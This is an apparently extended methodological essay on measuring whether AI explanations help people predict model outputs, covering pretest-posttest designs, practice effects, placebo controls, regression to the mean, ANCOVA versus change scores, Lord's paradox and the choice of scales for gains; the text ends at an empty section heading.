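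The statistician Andrew Gelman described this mistake in a blog post, *the difference* (2005). In *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), he shows that p-values of .2 and .005 can come from estimates only about 1.5 standard errors apart. If both estimates have the same standard error, their difference is about 1.1 times its own standard error. LIME's p-value of .014 and the anchor rules' .234 are closer together than that.

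Chen and colleagues write that participants with LIME gained more than twice as much accuracy as those with any other method. The estimates support this claim, since the next highest on the income data was 5.27 points, but the claim doesn't account for the uncertainty in those estimates.

The contrast between datasets is also uncertain. The effect of LIME was 11.25 points on income data and 0.99 on movie reviews, but a rough calculation gives a p-value of about .12 for the difference. For prototypes, the difference between the counterfactual and forward tests has a p-value of about .06. Hase and Bansal's conclusion that a method may work in one domain and not in another is plausible, but these data are only weak evidence for it.

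Later evidence gives some support to the idea that LIME's value depends on the task. Chen and colleagues asked people whether a model's output would go up if one feature of the input increased. Accuracy was 69.4% with LIME and 48.6% without explanations, a significant difference. When people had to spot a fault in a model's training data, they scored 48.0% with LIME and 40.7% when they saw only the model's predictions, a difference that was not significant. These figures compare separate groups, so they aren't explanation effects.

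### Did people know which explanations helped them?

Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7. If people can recognise a helpful explanation, researchers could ask for ratings instead of running prediction tests. Hase and Bansal checked whether people were right more often in the second round of the counterfactual test when they had rated the explanation highly.

Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted the model better when they rated its explanations higher. On movie reviews, rating an explanation 5 instead of 4 went with a change of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. On income data, the interval was −2.6 to 5.3. Because some people generally give higher ratings than others, Hase and Bansal also measured each rating relative to the participant's own average. On movie reviews, a rating one standard deviation above that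 average went with a change of between −3.9 and 12.2 points.

LIME and the composite explanations received the highest average ratings on both datasets. On income data, the composite explanations averaged 5.10 out of 7, but their estimated effect was only 0.33 points. Prototypes had the lowest average rating on income data.

Hase and Bansal acknowledge that these intervals are too wide to show that ratings are useless. An increase of 5 points per step on the scale would add up to about 30 points between the lowest and highest ratings, which would be a strong relationship. The analysis also measures whether ratings are related to getting a prediction right, not whether the explanation improved the prediction. Even a clear association would not have shown that people can tell which explanations help them, because they might rate an explanation highly when the item is easy and get the item right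 for the same reason.

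## Would people have improved without explanations?

People might have improved without explanations. By the second round of Hase and Bansal's 2020 study, participants had seen explanations, but they had also practiced more, seen more of the model's outputs and had more time to get tired. No group went through both rounds without explanations, so we don't know how much accuracy would have changed anyway.

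Methodologists call this a one-group pretest-posttest design. *Moving Beyond Simplistic Research Design in Health Professions Education*, a workshop guide for researchers, uses it as an example of a popular design that can't prove an intervention caused a change.

### What else changes between the two rounds

We can write the measured change as a sum:

Measured change = effect of the explanations + effect of seeing the examples again + effect of answering the same items again − fatigue − forgetting

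Researchers want to know the first term, but subtracting Pre accuracy from Post accuracy gives them the whole sum.

The forward test does not remove any of the five terms. Participants would probably learn something from rereading the 16 examples even without explanations, since some of them found it hard to remember what they had learned. By then they also know what the test items are like, so a participant who struggled with sarcastic reviews in the first round can check how the model classified the sarcastic examples.

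The counterfactual test has no separate examples, but its items also teach people about the model, because each comes with the model's output on the original input. A participant has seen only one output when she answers the first item, but she has seen all 32 by the start of the second round. If she spots a pattern at item 20, she can't apply it to the first 19 items until the second round. Forgetting matters less in this test, because the explanations stay in view.

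Research on ability tests gives a rough idea of how much a second attempt can raise scores. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, report that people who retake a test score 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations higher on average if the items are identical, and 0.22 to 0.23 higher if the items are different but comparable. Gains are also larger when the second attempt comes soon after the first. Hase and Bansal used identical items and a short interval, both of which are associated with larger gains. A meta-analysis described in *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* found that a third attempt can raise scores further, after which they seem to level off.

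If participants' accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a gain of 0.4 standard deviations would be 4 points. Twelve of Hase and Bansal's 20 estimates were smaller than that. The comparison is loose, however, because people can often solve a puzzle by thinking about it for longer, but someone who knows nothing about a model can't work out its output just by thinking.

### The objection to a fixed order

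Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticise an earlier study because its participants saw the same items first without explanations and then with them, "always in that order". They argue that this creates learning effects that can "heavily bias" the results. They describe the items as images, but the paper they cite, by Hase and Bansal, used reviews and facts about people.

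Hase and Bansal's design offers some protection against gains from practice, because they describe no step in which participants found out whether their predictions were right. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* notes that people who recognise an item may remember their earlier answer. If they repeat that answer because they have had no feedback, their score stays the same. The large gains from practice in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' study came when workers got immediate feedback.

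These points weaken the objection but don't remove it. Sommer and Arendasy cite studies in which people found better strategies for ability tests with little or no feedback. And participants in the forward test did get more information between rounds, because they saw the model's outputs on the 16 examples again.

The results suggest different answers for the two tests. In the forward test, the average effect was about −0.1 points, so unless the explanations did harm, practice and rereading can't have raised accuracy much more than fatigue and forgetting lowered it. In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose with all five methods, by about 6 points on average. A practice effect of about 6 points could produce that result even if the explanations did nothing.

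We can remove any practice effect that the methods share by comparing them with each other. The table does this for the two significant findings, treating the estimates as independent and weighting the other methods by their number of responses:

| Finding | Effect | Average effect of the other four methods | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, income data | 11.25 | 2.9 | 8.4 (−2 to 18) |
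| Prototypes, counterfactual test | 9.53 | 5.4 | 4.1 (−6 to 14) |

Neither difference is significant. Most of LIME's advantage remains, but more than half of the prototypes' gain also appears with the other methods. This comparison can understate the benefit of explanations, because it also removes any real benefit that all five methods share.

Researchers still use the fixed order. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 29 people to predict the next move of an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, first without an explanation and then with one. With explanations from the researchers' own method, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation, and about 14 and 18 times as high as with two weaker kinds of explanation.

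Together, these ratios imply that people did worse with the weaker explanations than on their first attempt, so a second attempt didn't guarantee improvement. Practice could still have helped a little, if the weaker explanations misled people enough to outweigh the benefit.

### Why reversing the order doesn't help

The usual remedy for order effects is to have half the participants go through the conditions in the opposite order. This works if one condition doesn't affect how people do in the next. But people who see explanations first still know what they learned when they later predict without them.

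Suppose that people start at 70%, explanations add 4 points, and a second attempt adds 6 points. If people remember the explanations perfectly, the results are:

| Order | First round | Second round | Accuracy with explanations minus accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations, then with | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| With explanations, then without | 74% | 80% | −6 points |

Averaging the two differences cancels out the practice effect, but it also cancels out half of the true effect, leaving 2 points.

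The order in which people work with and without help can determine whether the help appears to improve their performance. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), which tested a decision aid rather than explanations, people controlled simulated drones with and without the aid. They performed better with the aid only if they had worked without it first. In the opposite order, they performed about the same in both conditions. This could be because practice added to the benefit of the aid in one order and offset it in the other, or because people kept using what the aid taught them.

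For this reason, some researchers choose a fixed order. In *ReLay* (2026), participants first read fixed plain-language summaries of research abstracts and later used an interactive language model to understand other abstracts. The researchers expected skills from the interactive sessions to carry over to ordinary reading more than the reverse. They acknowledge that they can't completely rule out practice or fatigue, but they found no consistent trend of gradual improvement within each condition and a clear jump when participants switched to the interactive version.

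A similar check on Hase and Bansal's data would show whether accuracy rose during the first round. It would not detect a gain from rereading the examples, because people reread them between the rounds, when the explanations also appear.

### How much do people improve without explanations?

Colin and colleagues' experiment included groups that never saw a real explanation. They recruited 1,150 people online and assigned each to a single condition. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new images. One group saw no explanations, and another saw a placebo, a map of the parts of each image that stand out to the eye, computed without using the classifier.

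There were three datasets. In Husky vs. Wolf, the classifier relied on the background instead of the animal. In Leaves, it distinguished two plant families. The third dataset, from the ImageNet collection, consisted of kit foxes and red foxes, which the classifier often confused. These are the two groups' simulation accuracies:

| Dataset and group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
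| Husky vs. Wolf, no explanations | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Husky vs. Wolf, placebo | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% |
| Leaves, no explanations | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| Leaves, placebo | 72.0% | 78.0% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet, no explanations | 58.8% | 62.2% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet, placebo | 60.7% | 59.2% | 48.5% |

Suppose a researcher had tested people after the first session, added an explanation to the second, and tested them again. Even if the explanation made no difference, the before-and-after calculation would have given an effect of 10.5 points on Husky vs. Wolf and 6.7 on Leaves. These effects are about as large as the two significant ones in the 2020 study.

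Hase and Bansal's participants probably learned less between rounds than Colin and colleagues' did, because they saw the same 16 examples again, while Colin and colleagues added five new ones in every session. But rereading may have helped memory more in Hase and Bansal's study, because Colin and colleagues let people look back at the latest five examples during each test, so they had less need to remember them.

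Each figure in the table comes from about 30 people who made seven predictions each, so its standard error is about 3 points or more. The fall from 66.2% to 62.9% could easily be due to chance. People don't always improve, though. On ImageNet, accuracy without explanations ended where it began, and accuracy with the placebo fell by 12 points.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, published in December 2025, compared three groups of 63 people on a very different task. Participants chose the age at which a person or couple should start claiming US Social Security retirement benefits to receive the most money over their lifetimes. An online calculator supplied the right answers. People worked through ten practice scenarios and ten test scenarios. After each practice scenario, one group read an informative explanation, one read a placebo, and one read nothing. Nobody received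 explanations during the test. The table shows how far people's choices were from the best age, on average:

| Group | Error in practice (years) | Error in the test (years) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 3.23 | 2.87 | −11.3% |
| Placebo explanations | 3.36 | 3.05 | −9.3% |
| Informative explanations | 2.95 | 2.52 | −14.5% |

The average error fell by 0.43 years with informative explanations and by 0.36 years, more than four-fifths as much, without any explanations. Someone who saw only the bottom row could easily credit the explanations with the whole improvement.

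These participants had a better opportunity to learn than Hase and Bansal's. All three groups saw the correct ages after every practice scenario, so feedback may have caused much of the shared improvement. The task also differs from a simulation test because the calculator's answer counted as the truth, so participants never had to predict an output they believed was wrong.

### Difference in differences

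A control group makes it possible to subtract the improvement that would have happened anyway. Let *E* be the effect of the explanations, and let *L* be everything else that changes accuracy between the rounds: the second look at the examples, the second attempt at the items, fatigue and forgetting. The accuracy of the group with explanations changes by *E* + *L*. The control group goes through the same phases without explanations, so its accuracy changes by *L*. Subtracting one from the other leaves *E*:

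Difference in differences = (Post − Pre with explanations) − (Post − Pre without explanations)

Suppose accuracy rises from 70% to 80% in the group with explanations and from 70% to 76% in the control group. The changes are 10 and 6 points, so the explanations added 4 points. A study without the control group would have reported an effect of 10 points.

The calculation assumes that *L* is the same in both groups. Statisticians call this parallel trends, meaning that the two groups' average outcomes would have followed parallel paths if neither had received the treatment (*CausalReasoningBenchmark*, 2026). Under this assumption and some technical conditions, the calculation gives the average effect on the people who received the treatment, a standard result set out in *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025).

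Nobody can check the assumption directly, because we never see how the group with explanations would have done without them. Assigning people to groups at random makes the assumption much more plausible, because the groups then differ only by chance at the start. But the groups can still diverge during the study. For example, control participants may get bored and skim when they have to reread 16 examples with nothing new in them. If boredom cut their improvement from 6 points to 3, the estimated effect of the explanations would rise from 4 points to 7.

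The assumption also depends on the scale used to measure change. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) points out that people may agree that two groups would change equally but disagree about the scale, and that there is usually no logical reason to prefer one. The choice of scale can change the answer if the groups start at different accuracies. In the example above, both groups start at 70%, so on any scale we would expect the group with explanations to reach 76% without them.

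Difference in differences also requires a first measurement that explanations haven't already affected. In the Social Security study, the calculation gives an effect of only 0.07 years, or less than a month. But people in the informative group began reading explanations after their first practice scenario, and their average error during practice was already the lowest of the three groups. Subtracting the practice errors may therefore remove part of the benefit. In the test alone, the informative group's error was 0.35 years lower than in the group without explanations. This difference was not significant (p = .07), but the informative group earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy (p = .04).

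A control group can also reveal a benefit that a before-and-after comparison would hide. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an earlier study by the same three researchers, which used chess puzzles. Scores rewarded people for solving a puzzle quickly and in few moves. From practice to test, scores fell by 7.3% without explanations and rose by 2.2% with informative ones. The gain relative to the control group was therefore 9.5 percentage points, although the 2.2% rise alone looks like almost no effect.

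The chess scores probably fell in part because the program recommended moves after mistakes during practice but gave no help in the test. The chess study has the same weakness as the Social Security study, since people saw explanations during practice. The test scores of the informative group and the group without explanations did not differ significantly.

Subtracting the control group's change also adds noise. If each group's change has a standard error of 4.5 points, as for LIME on income data, the difference between them has a standard error of about 6.4 points. An effect would have to be about 18 points or more for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Adding a control group to a study as small as Hase and Bansal's would remove a source of bias but leave the estimate too imprecise to be very useful.

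### What does a placebo explanation add?

An explanation also gives people something extra to read or look at, which may lead them to spend longer on each example, try harder or feel more confident. Any of these could affect their accuracy even if the explanation contains nothing useful. If the control group sees only the examples, the difference-in-differences estimate includes these influences in the effect of the explanations.

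A placebo group separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of having something that looks like an explanation. Suppose accuracy rises by 10 points with real explanations, by 7 with placebos and by 6 with neither. Then people would have gained 6 of the 10 points without explanations, 1 came from having something that looks like an explanation, and 3 came from the information about the model in the real explanations.

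In the Social Security study, the placebos repeated what participants already knew. For example, participants saw that 70 was the best age for one person to file, then read that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual". The informative explanation for the same case was that the person had a long lifespan and should file later to increase the monthly payments, a principle people can apply to new cases.

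The placebos didn't help. Shymanski and colleagues concluded that any difference in test error between placebos and no explanations was smaller than half a year. Informative explanations led to significantly lower errors than placebos, yet people were equally satisfied with the agent whether it gave informative explanations or placebos.

Placebos can affect confidence even when they don't affect accuracy. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models judge the forecasts of a model that predicts a household's electricity use. Written explanations made the judges more confident but no more accurate on any of five tasks. A placebo control indicated that the extra confidence came from the presence of text, not its content. Because the judges were language models, this is at most a hint about human readers.

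A good placebo should give people no useful information, but also not mislead them, which is hard to achieve. Colin and colleagues write that their placebo maps made people worse at predicting the classifier, and conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none. Their figures only partly support this. Averaged over the three sessions, accuracy with the placebo was 3.0 points lower than without explanations on Husky vs. Wolf and 3.8 points lower on ImageNet, but 1.6 points higher on Leaves. With about 30 people per group, all three differences could be due to chance.

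The concern is reasonable, though, because a map that highlights the animal could mislead people about a classifier that relies on the background. Shymanski and colleagues consider random, misleading or false explanations generally unsuitable as a baseline for this kind of comparison. If a placebo lowers accuracy by 3 points, a real explanation that has no effect will appear to raise it by 3 points. A study can detect this by including a group without explanations, which will do better than the placebo group.

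## What if people start from different accuracies?

Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but in any one study chance can put a group several points ahead before anyone has seen an explanation. This happened in Novoa-Paradela and colleagues' study of a filter for off-topic product reviews, and the group that started highest then lost the most accuracy.

The participants were students and staff at the researchers' university. Each person saw one of three kinds of explanation:

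- Frequent-term explanations listed any words in the review that often appear in reviews of chocolate bars, the product that the filter was built for.
- SHAP, a widely used method, scores each word for its influence on the output. Participants saw only the five most influential words.
- GPT-3, a language model, wrote a paragraph justifying the output. It had the review, the output and a description of the task, but no information about how the model worked.

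The table gives each group's average in percentage points, with the standard deviation between participants after the ± sign:

| Explanations | Participants | Pre accuracy | Post accuracy | Explanation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent terms | 78 | 76.2 ± 13.0 | 72.8 ± 13.8 | −3.4 ± 12.7 |
| SHAP | 89 | 72.4 ± 14.9 | 71.9 ± 14.9 | −0.5 ± 13.8 |
| GPT-3 | 77 | 69.7 ± 15.2 | 70.1 ± 17.1 | 0.4 ± 14.3 |

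All three groups predicted the same reviews, so the explanations can't have caused the 6.5-point gap in Pre accuracy between the first group and the last. If random groups of this size differ only by chance, gaps this large arise about 2% of the time. It was an unlucky draw, though not an incredible one. (The group sizes add up to 244, although the study reports 241 participants, so calculations based on them are slightly approximate.)

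### How much of the variation is luck?

Novoa-Paradela and colleagues took the large standard deviations as a sign that participants differed a lot from each other. But each participant predicted only ten reviews per round, and scores on ten items vary a lot by chance. If everyone has the same chance of getting each item right, the standard deviation of their scores is:

Standard deviation from luck = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of items)

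If all the participants predicted the model with the same 73% accuracy, luck alone would give their scores on ten items a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The observed standard deviations in the first round were close to this, at 13.0, 14.9 and 15.2 points. With 32 items, luck would produce a standard deviation of only about 8 points.

The formula slightly overstates the role of luck, because some reviews are easier than others. If people had a 90% chance of being right on half of the reviews and a 56% chance on the rest, the average would still be 73%, but the standard deviation from luck would fall to 13 points. Some participants were probably better than others, but the spread of scores isn't good evidence of it.

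The changes in accuracy between rounds also look much like chance. Suppose each participant changes two of her ten predictions, and each change is equally likely to raise or lower her accuracy by 10 points. The standard deviation of the total change in accuracy is then 10 × √2, or about 14 points. The study's standard deviations were 12.7, 13.8 and 14.3.

### What can we conclude about the three methods?

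Luck matters much less for a group's average than for one person's score. Dividing the standard deviation of the effect by the square root of the group size gives the standard error:

| Explanations | Effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent terms | −3.4 | 1.4 | −6.2 to −0.6 |
| SHAP | −0.5 | 1.5 | −3.4 to 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | −2.8 to 3.6 |

None of the intervals extends to a gain of 4 points. This is much stronger evidence against a large benefit than Hase and Bansal's 18 nonsignificant results, most of which were compatible with a gain of 10 points. Averaged over all participants, accuracy fell by 1.1 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 0.6.

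The study had no control group, so fatigue could have hidden a small benefit. The intervals also apply only to the ten reviews that everyone predicted. If the effect of frequent terms varied between reviews with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error for reviews in general would be about 2.9 points instead of 1.4.

The fall with frequent terms is significant on its own (p ≈ .02), but not after a Bonferroni correction for three tests. The largest difference between methods is 3.8 points, between frequent terms and GPT-3, with an interval from −0.5 to 8.1. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues rightly declined to pick a best method.

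They also broke the results down by field of study and noted that only natural scientists improved, by 4.5 points. With 33 natural scientists, the interval is −0.1 to 9.1. One such result among five fields is weak evidence that a scientific background helps.

Participants had 24 to 30 points left to gain, so a simple ceiling on accuracy doesn't explain the lack of improvement. But the practical limit may have been below 100%. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues suggest that some reviews were ambiguous, and it is hard to predict the model's output on a borderline review.

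After the prediction test, all participants ranked the three kinds of explanation by how well each helped them understand the model's output. Frequent terms came first, with an average rank of 1.6, followed by GPT-3 at 1.7 and SHAP at 2.1. People preferred the method with the worst measured effect, but the effects are too uncertain to conclude much from this mismatch.

### Regression to the mean

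A participant's first score depends partly on how well she can predict the model and partly on luck. People with the highest first scores have usually had good luck, which may not last, so their second scores tend to be lower. People with the lowest first scores tend to improve. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens even if nobody's ability changes.

Each person regresses toward her own average. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* gives the example of a professional darts player who averages 26 points a round and a beginner who averages 16. If both score 27, we should expect the beginner to do much worse in the next round, because she was 11 points above her average and the professional was only 1 point above his.

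The strength of the effect depends on the correlation between the two scores. The review study doesn't report this correlation, but we can calculate it from the standard deviations with a rule that Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, apply to medical trials:

Correlation = (Pre SD² + Post SD² − change SD²) ÷ (2 × Pre SD × Post SD)

The results are 0.55 for frequent terms, 0.57 for SHAP and 0.61 for GPT-3. In the SHAP group, a person who started 20 points above average would therefore be expected to finish about 11 points above average, with accuracy falling from about 92% to 83%. A person who started 20 points below average would be expected to improve from about 52% to 60%.

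Sorting participants by their first scores could easily mislead a researcher into concluding that SHAP helps weak predictors and harms strong ones. Clifton and Clifton describe the same mistake with blood pressure, which tends to fall most in patients who started with the highest readings, though that alone doesn't mean the treatment works better for them.

Regression to the mean would probably have been stronger with new reviews in the second round. Participants saw the same ten reviews twice, so a lucky guess in the first round counted again in the second if the participant kept her answer.

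Good and bad luck largely cancel out across a big sample, so regression to the mean has little effect on the average change of all participants. It becomes a problem when a group starts high or low. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* notes that the averages of such groups also tend to move toward the average of the whole sample.

In the review study, overall Pre accuracy was 72.8%. The frequent-terms group started 3.4 points above that average, and the GPT-3 group started 3.1 points below it. Across the three groups, a participant who started 10 points ahead of another in the same group finished about 6.2 points ahead on average. If the group averages behaved in the same way, regression to the mean alone would lower the frequent-terms group's accuracy by 1.3 points and raise the GPT-3 group's by 1.2, which would account for 2.5 of the 3.8 points between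 their effects.

Hase and Bansal checked whether regression to the mean, which creates false gains in groups that start low, could have produced their results. For each dataset and type of test, the group with the largest gain started above the overall average, except in one case where it started 1.15 points below. Regressing all the way to the average would have added only those 1.15 points to that group's gain.

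The check is reassuring about the largest gains, but it doesn't cover the methods that seemed to fail. If a method's group happened to start with high accuracy, the method would look less helpful than it was. This may have happened with frequent terms in the review study.

### Comparing changes or adjusting for Pre accuracy

Instead of comparing how much each group changed, researchers can compare the Post accuracies of people who had the same Pre accuracy. The standard method is analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA, which fits this equation to the participants' scores:

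Post accuracy = *a* + *b* × Pre accuracy + *c* × group

Here "group" is 1 for people in one group and 0 for people in the other. The number *b* is the share of a difference in Pre accuracy that remains, on average, in the second round. The number *c* is the difference between the groups after this adjustment:

*c* = difference in Post accuracy − *b* × difference in Pre accuracy

Comparing only the Post accuracies sets *b* to 0, and comparing changes sets it to 1. ANCOVA estimates *b* from the data. Clifton and Clifton point out that the estimate is rarely exactly 1, so comparing changes usually overcorrects for the first scores.

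In the review study, the three approaches give very different answers about frequent terms and GPT-3. The last row uses a value of *b* calculated from the published standard deviations, on the assumption that it is the same in every group:

| What we compare | *b* | Frequent terms minus GPT-3 (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post accuracy only | 0 | 2.7 | −2.2 to 7.6 |
| Changes in accuracy | 1 | −3.8 | −8.1 to 0.5 |
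| Post accuracy, adjusted for Pre accuracy | 0.62 | −1.3 | −5.3 to 2.7 |

Frequent terms look better than GPT-3 on Post accuracy because the group shown frequent terms started with higher accuracy. They look worse on the change in accuracy because that group lost part of its lead. Adjusting for starting accuracy removes most of the apparent difference between the methods, leaving effects of −2.1 points for frequent terms, −0.6 for SHAP and −0.8 for GPT-3.

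When people are assigned to groups at random, methodologists generally recommend ANCOVA. *Does Exercise Improve Cognitive Performance?* traces this consensus through several decades of work. ANCOVA adjusts for chance differences in starting accuracy without overcorrecting, and it is more precise than comparing changes in accuracy. If scores have the same spread in both rounds and a correlation of *r* between rounds, ANCOVA needs only (1 + *r*) ÷ 2 times as many participants as a comparison of changes. With a correlation of 0.6, that is 80% as many.

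The same advice applies to a study with a control group. The difference in differences compares changes, so it sets *b* to 1. If the explained group starts low by chance, some of its later improvement will be regression to the mean, and the estimated effect of the explanations will wrongly include it.

### Lord's paradox

ANCOVA can go wrong when the groups really are different. Suppose a study gives one kind of explanation to programmers and another to nurses. The programmers average 80% in both rounds and the nurses average 60% in both, so neither explanation shows any sign of an effect. Within each group, people end up 60% as far from the group's average in the second round as they were in the first.

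A comparison of changes gives a difference of zero. ANCOVA in effect compares a programmer and a nurse who both scored 70% in the first round:

| | Average of own group | First score | Expected second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| Nurse | 60% | 70% | 66% |

The programmer probably had bad luck in the first round and the nurse probably had good luck, so each then scores closer to her own group's average. ANCOVA would give an 8-point advantage to the explanation the programmers saw.

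This disagreement is Lord's paradox, named after the statistician Frederic Lord. In his example from 1967, a university wants to know whether the food in its dining halls affects men and women differently. *Lord’s Paradox and two network meta-analysis models* recreates the example with simulated students. Over the year, the women's average weight goes from 56.20 to 55.75 kg and the men's from 70.90 to 70.08 kg. One statistician compares these changes and finds no significant difference (p = .68). A second statistician compares men and women who started at the same weight and finds that the men end up heavier.

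The paradox also appears when each result is either right or wrong, like a single prediction. Van Breukelen (2026), in *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome*, constructed datasets with 1,000 people per group. In one, two existing groups started at different levels and changed equally. Comparing the changes showed no difference between the groups, but after adjustment for the first result, the odds of a positive outcome were twice as high in one group as in the other (p < .001).

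In another of Van Breukelen's datasets, people with a positive first result were more likely to join the treated group, and the treatment had no effect. The adjustment correctly showed no effect, but the comparison of changes showed a large one. A similar problem would arise if researchers gave explanations mainly to participants who had done badly in the first round.

Van Breukelen also found the paradox in real data, from a trial of letters designed to stop Dutch schoolchildren from smoking. Although schools were assigned at random, fewer children smoked at the start in the group that received letters than in the control group. After five months, the letters had a significant effect when the analysis adjusted for smoking at the start, but not when it compared changes in smoking. Four months later, the effect was significant only in the comparison of changes. At both times, the two methods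 contradicted each other less once Van Breukelen allowed for similarities between children at the same school.

The right method depends on how the groups were formed. If researchers form them after the first round, at random or based on people's first scores, they should adjust for Pre accuracy (ANCOVA). If the groups already existed, neither ANCOVA nor comparing changes is safe. Comparing changes requires parallel trends, and *Analyses of ‘change scores’ do not estimate causal effects in observational data* argues that such comparisons don't give meaningful causal estimates without randomisation. So ANCOVA can correct the comparison between frequent terms and GPT-3, but not the one between natural scientists and engineers.

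### Four ways to measure the same improvement

Even with perfectly measured accuracies, it isn't obvious how to compare improvements that start from different levels. Suppose one explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and another raises it from 85% to 92%. The answer to which helped more depends on the scale:

| Scale | Formula | 60% to 70% | 85% to 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Post − Pre | **10 points** | 7 points |
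| Ratio | Post ÷ Pre | **1.17** | 1.08 |
| Normalised gain | (Post − Pre) ÷ (1 − Pre) | 25% | **47%** |
| Change in log-odds | ln[Post ÷ (1 − Post)] − ln[Pre ÷ (1 − Pre)] | 0.44 | **0.71** |

The first explanation wins on the difference and the ratio, and the second wins on normalised gain and log-odds.

The difference is the explanation effect, and it is the easiest to interpret. With explanations, people correctly predict 10 more outputs out of 100 in the first case and 7 more in the second.

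Colin and colleagues use a ratio, which they call Utility-K. It divides the accuracy of people who studied K examples with explanations by the accuracy of other people who studied the same examples without them:

Utility-K = accuracy with explanations ÷ accuracy without explanations

A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference. After the first session on Husky vs. Wolf, people who had seen heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM scored 77.6%, compared with 55.7% for people without explanations, so Utility-K was 1.39. Colin and colleagues combined the values from the three sessions into a single score of 1.34.

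Normalised gain is the improvement divided by the largest possible improvement. It became known through physics teaching, after Hake used it in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (1998) to compare 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students in total. The students came from high schools, colleges and universities and started with very different levels of knowledge, so comparing raw improvements would have favoured courses whose students had more left to learn. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applies the same formula to language models' explanations of themselves.

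The ratio and normalised gain can rank improvements differently because the ratio compares an improvement with what people already got right, while normalised gain compares it with what they got wrong. A rise from 60% to 70% increases correct predictions by a sixth and removes a quarter of the errors. A rise from 85% to 92% increases correct predictions by about a twelfth but removes almost half of the errors.

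The log-odds scale treats correct predictions and errors symmetrically. The odds are the number of correct predictions per error, so an accuracy of 60% means odds of 1.5. Taking the logarithm turns equal ratios of odds into equal steps. On this scale, going from 50% to 60% is the same improvement as going from 90% to about 93%, because both multiply the odds by 1.5.

Colin and colleagues' results contain a real case of the disagreement. These are the average accuracies over three sessions for people who saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, another of the methods they tested:

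| | Husky vs. Wolf | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 61.6% | 75.2% |
| With SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% |
| Difference | **12.4 points** | 9.8 points |
| Ratio | **1.20** | 1.13 |
| Normalised gain | 32% | **40%** |
| Change in log-odds | 0.57 | **0.63** |

SmoothGrad helped more with dogs and wolves on the first two scales, and more with leaves on the other two. The groups were small, so these differences could be due to chance.

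### Choosing a scale

All four scales give the same result on whether an explanation helped or harmed, and they rank explanations in the same order if everyone starts from the same accuracy. The choice of scale matters when we compare people, tasks or studies with different starting accuracies.

The choice of scale can even reverse the conclusion of a study with a control group. Suppose the explained group goes from 60% to 70% accuracy and the control group goes from 85% to 92%. The explained group gained 3 percentage points more than the control group, but 0.27 less on the log-odds scale. Such a large starting gap is very unlikely with random assignment, but could easily arise between existing groups.

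The ratio is the hardest scale to defend for tasks with two possible outputs, because people who know nothing about the model still get half of the answers right. Suppose that people either know an answer or guess between the two outputs. If their accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, the share of answers they know rises from 20% to 40%. The ratio is then 1.17 for accuracy but 2 for knowledge. Normalised gain is 25% for both, because guessing halves both the improvement and the room for improvement.

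Log-odds suit statistical models of individual right and wrong predictions, but they are hard to interpret. Their size can also depend on the choice of statistical model. Van Breukelen analysed one invented randomised trial with two standard methods for repeated measurements and got effects of 1.02 and 0.81. The methods estimate slightly different effects, one for individuals and the other for the population average.

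The difference is the best measure for someone who wants to know how many more outputs users will predict correctly. Normalised gain makes more sense for comparing explanations across easy and hard tasks, but it assumes that the last few errors are as easy to remove as the first few. They may be harder, because the errors that remain at 90% accuracy could come from the strangest outputs, which no short explanation would help people predict. If a study reports both Pre and Post accuracy, readers can calculate any of the four measures.

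### When nobody could reach 100%

Normalised gain usually treats 100% as the highest possible accuracy. That is reasonable for a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input, but less so for a language model, which may answer "yes" on one run and "no" on the next.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question on 80% of runs. Someone who understands the model perfectly will predict "yes" and still be wrong 20% of the time. The highest accuracy anyone can expect on a set of questions is the average probability of the model's most common answer to each one. If the model always gives the same answer to half of the questions and splits 80 to 20 on the rest, that maximum is 90%.

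We can put this ceiling into the formula:

Normalised gain = (Post − Pre) ÷ (ceiling − Pre)

With a ceiling of 90%, a rise from 70% to 80% is half of the possible improvement. The usual formula would give only a third, because it includes errors that the explanations could not have prevented.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated the ceiling for two language models by running each of them many times on the same questions. Always predicting a model's most common answer would have given a normalised gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Given the accuracies without explanations, these limits correspond to accuracy ceilings of about 94% and 97%. The measured gains were almost identical, at 35.6% and 34.9%, but they were about 46% and 38% of the achievable gains.

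### Why normalised gain is unstable near the ceiling

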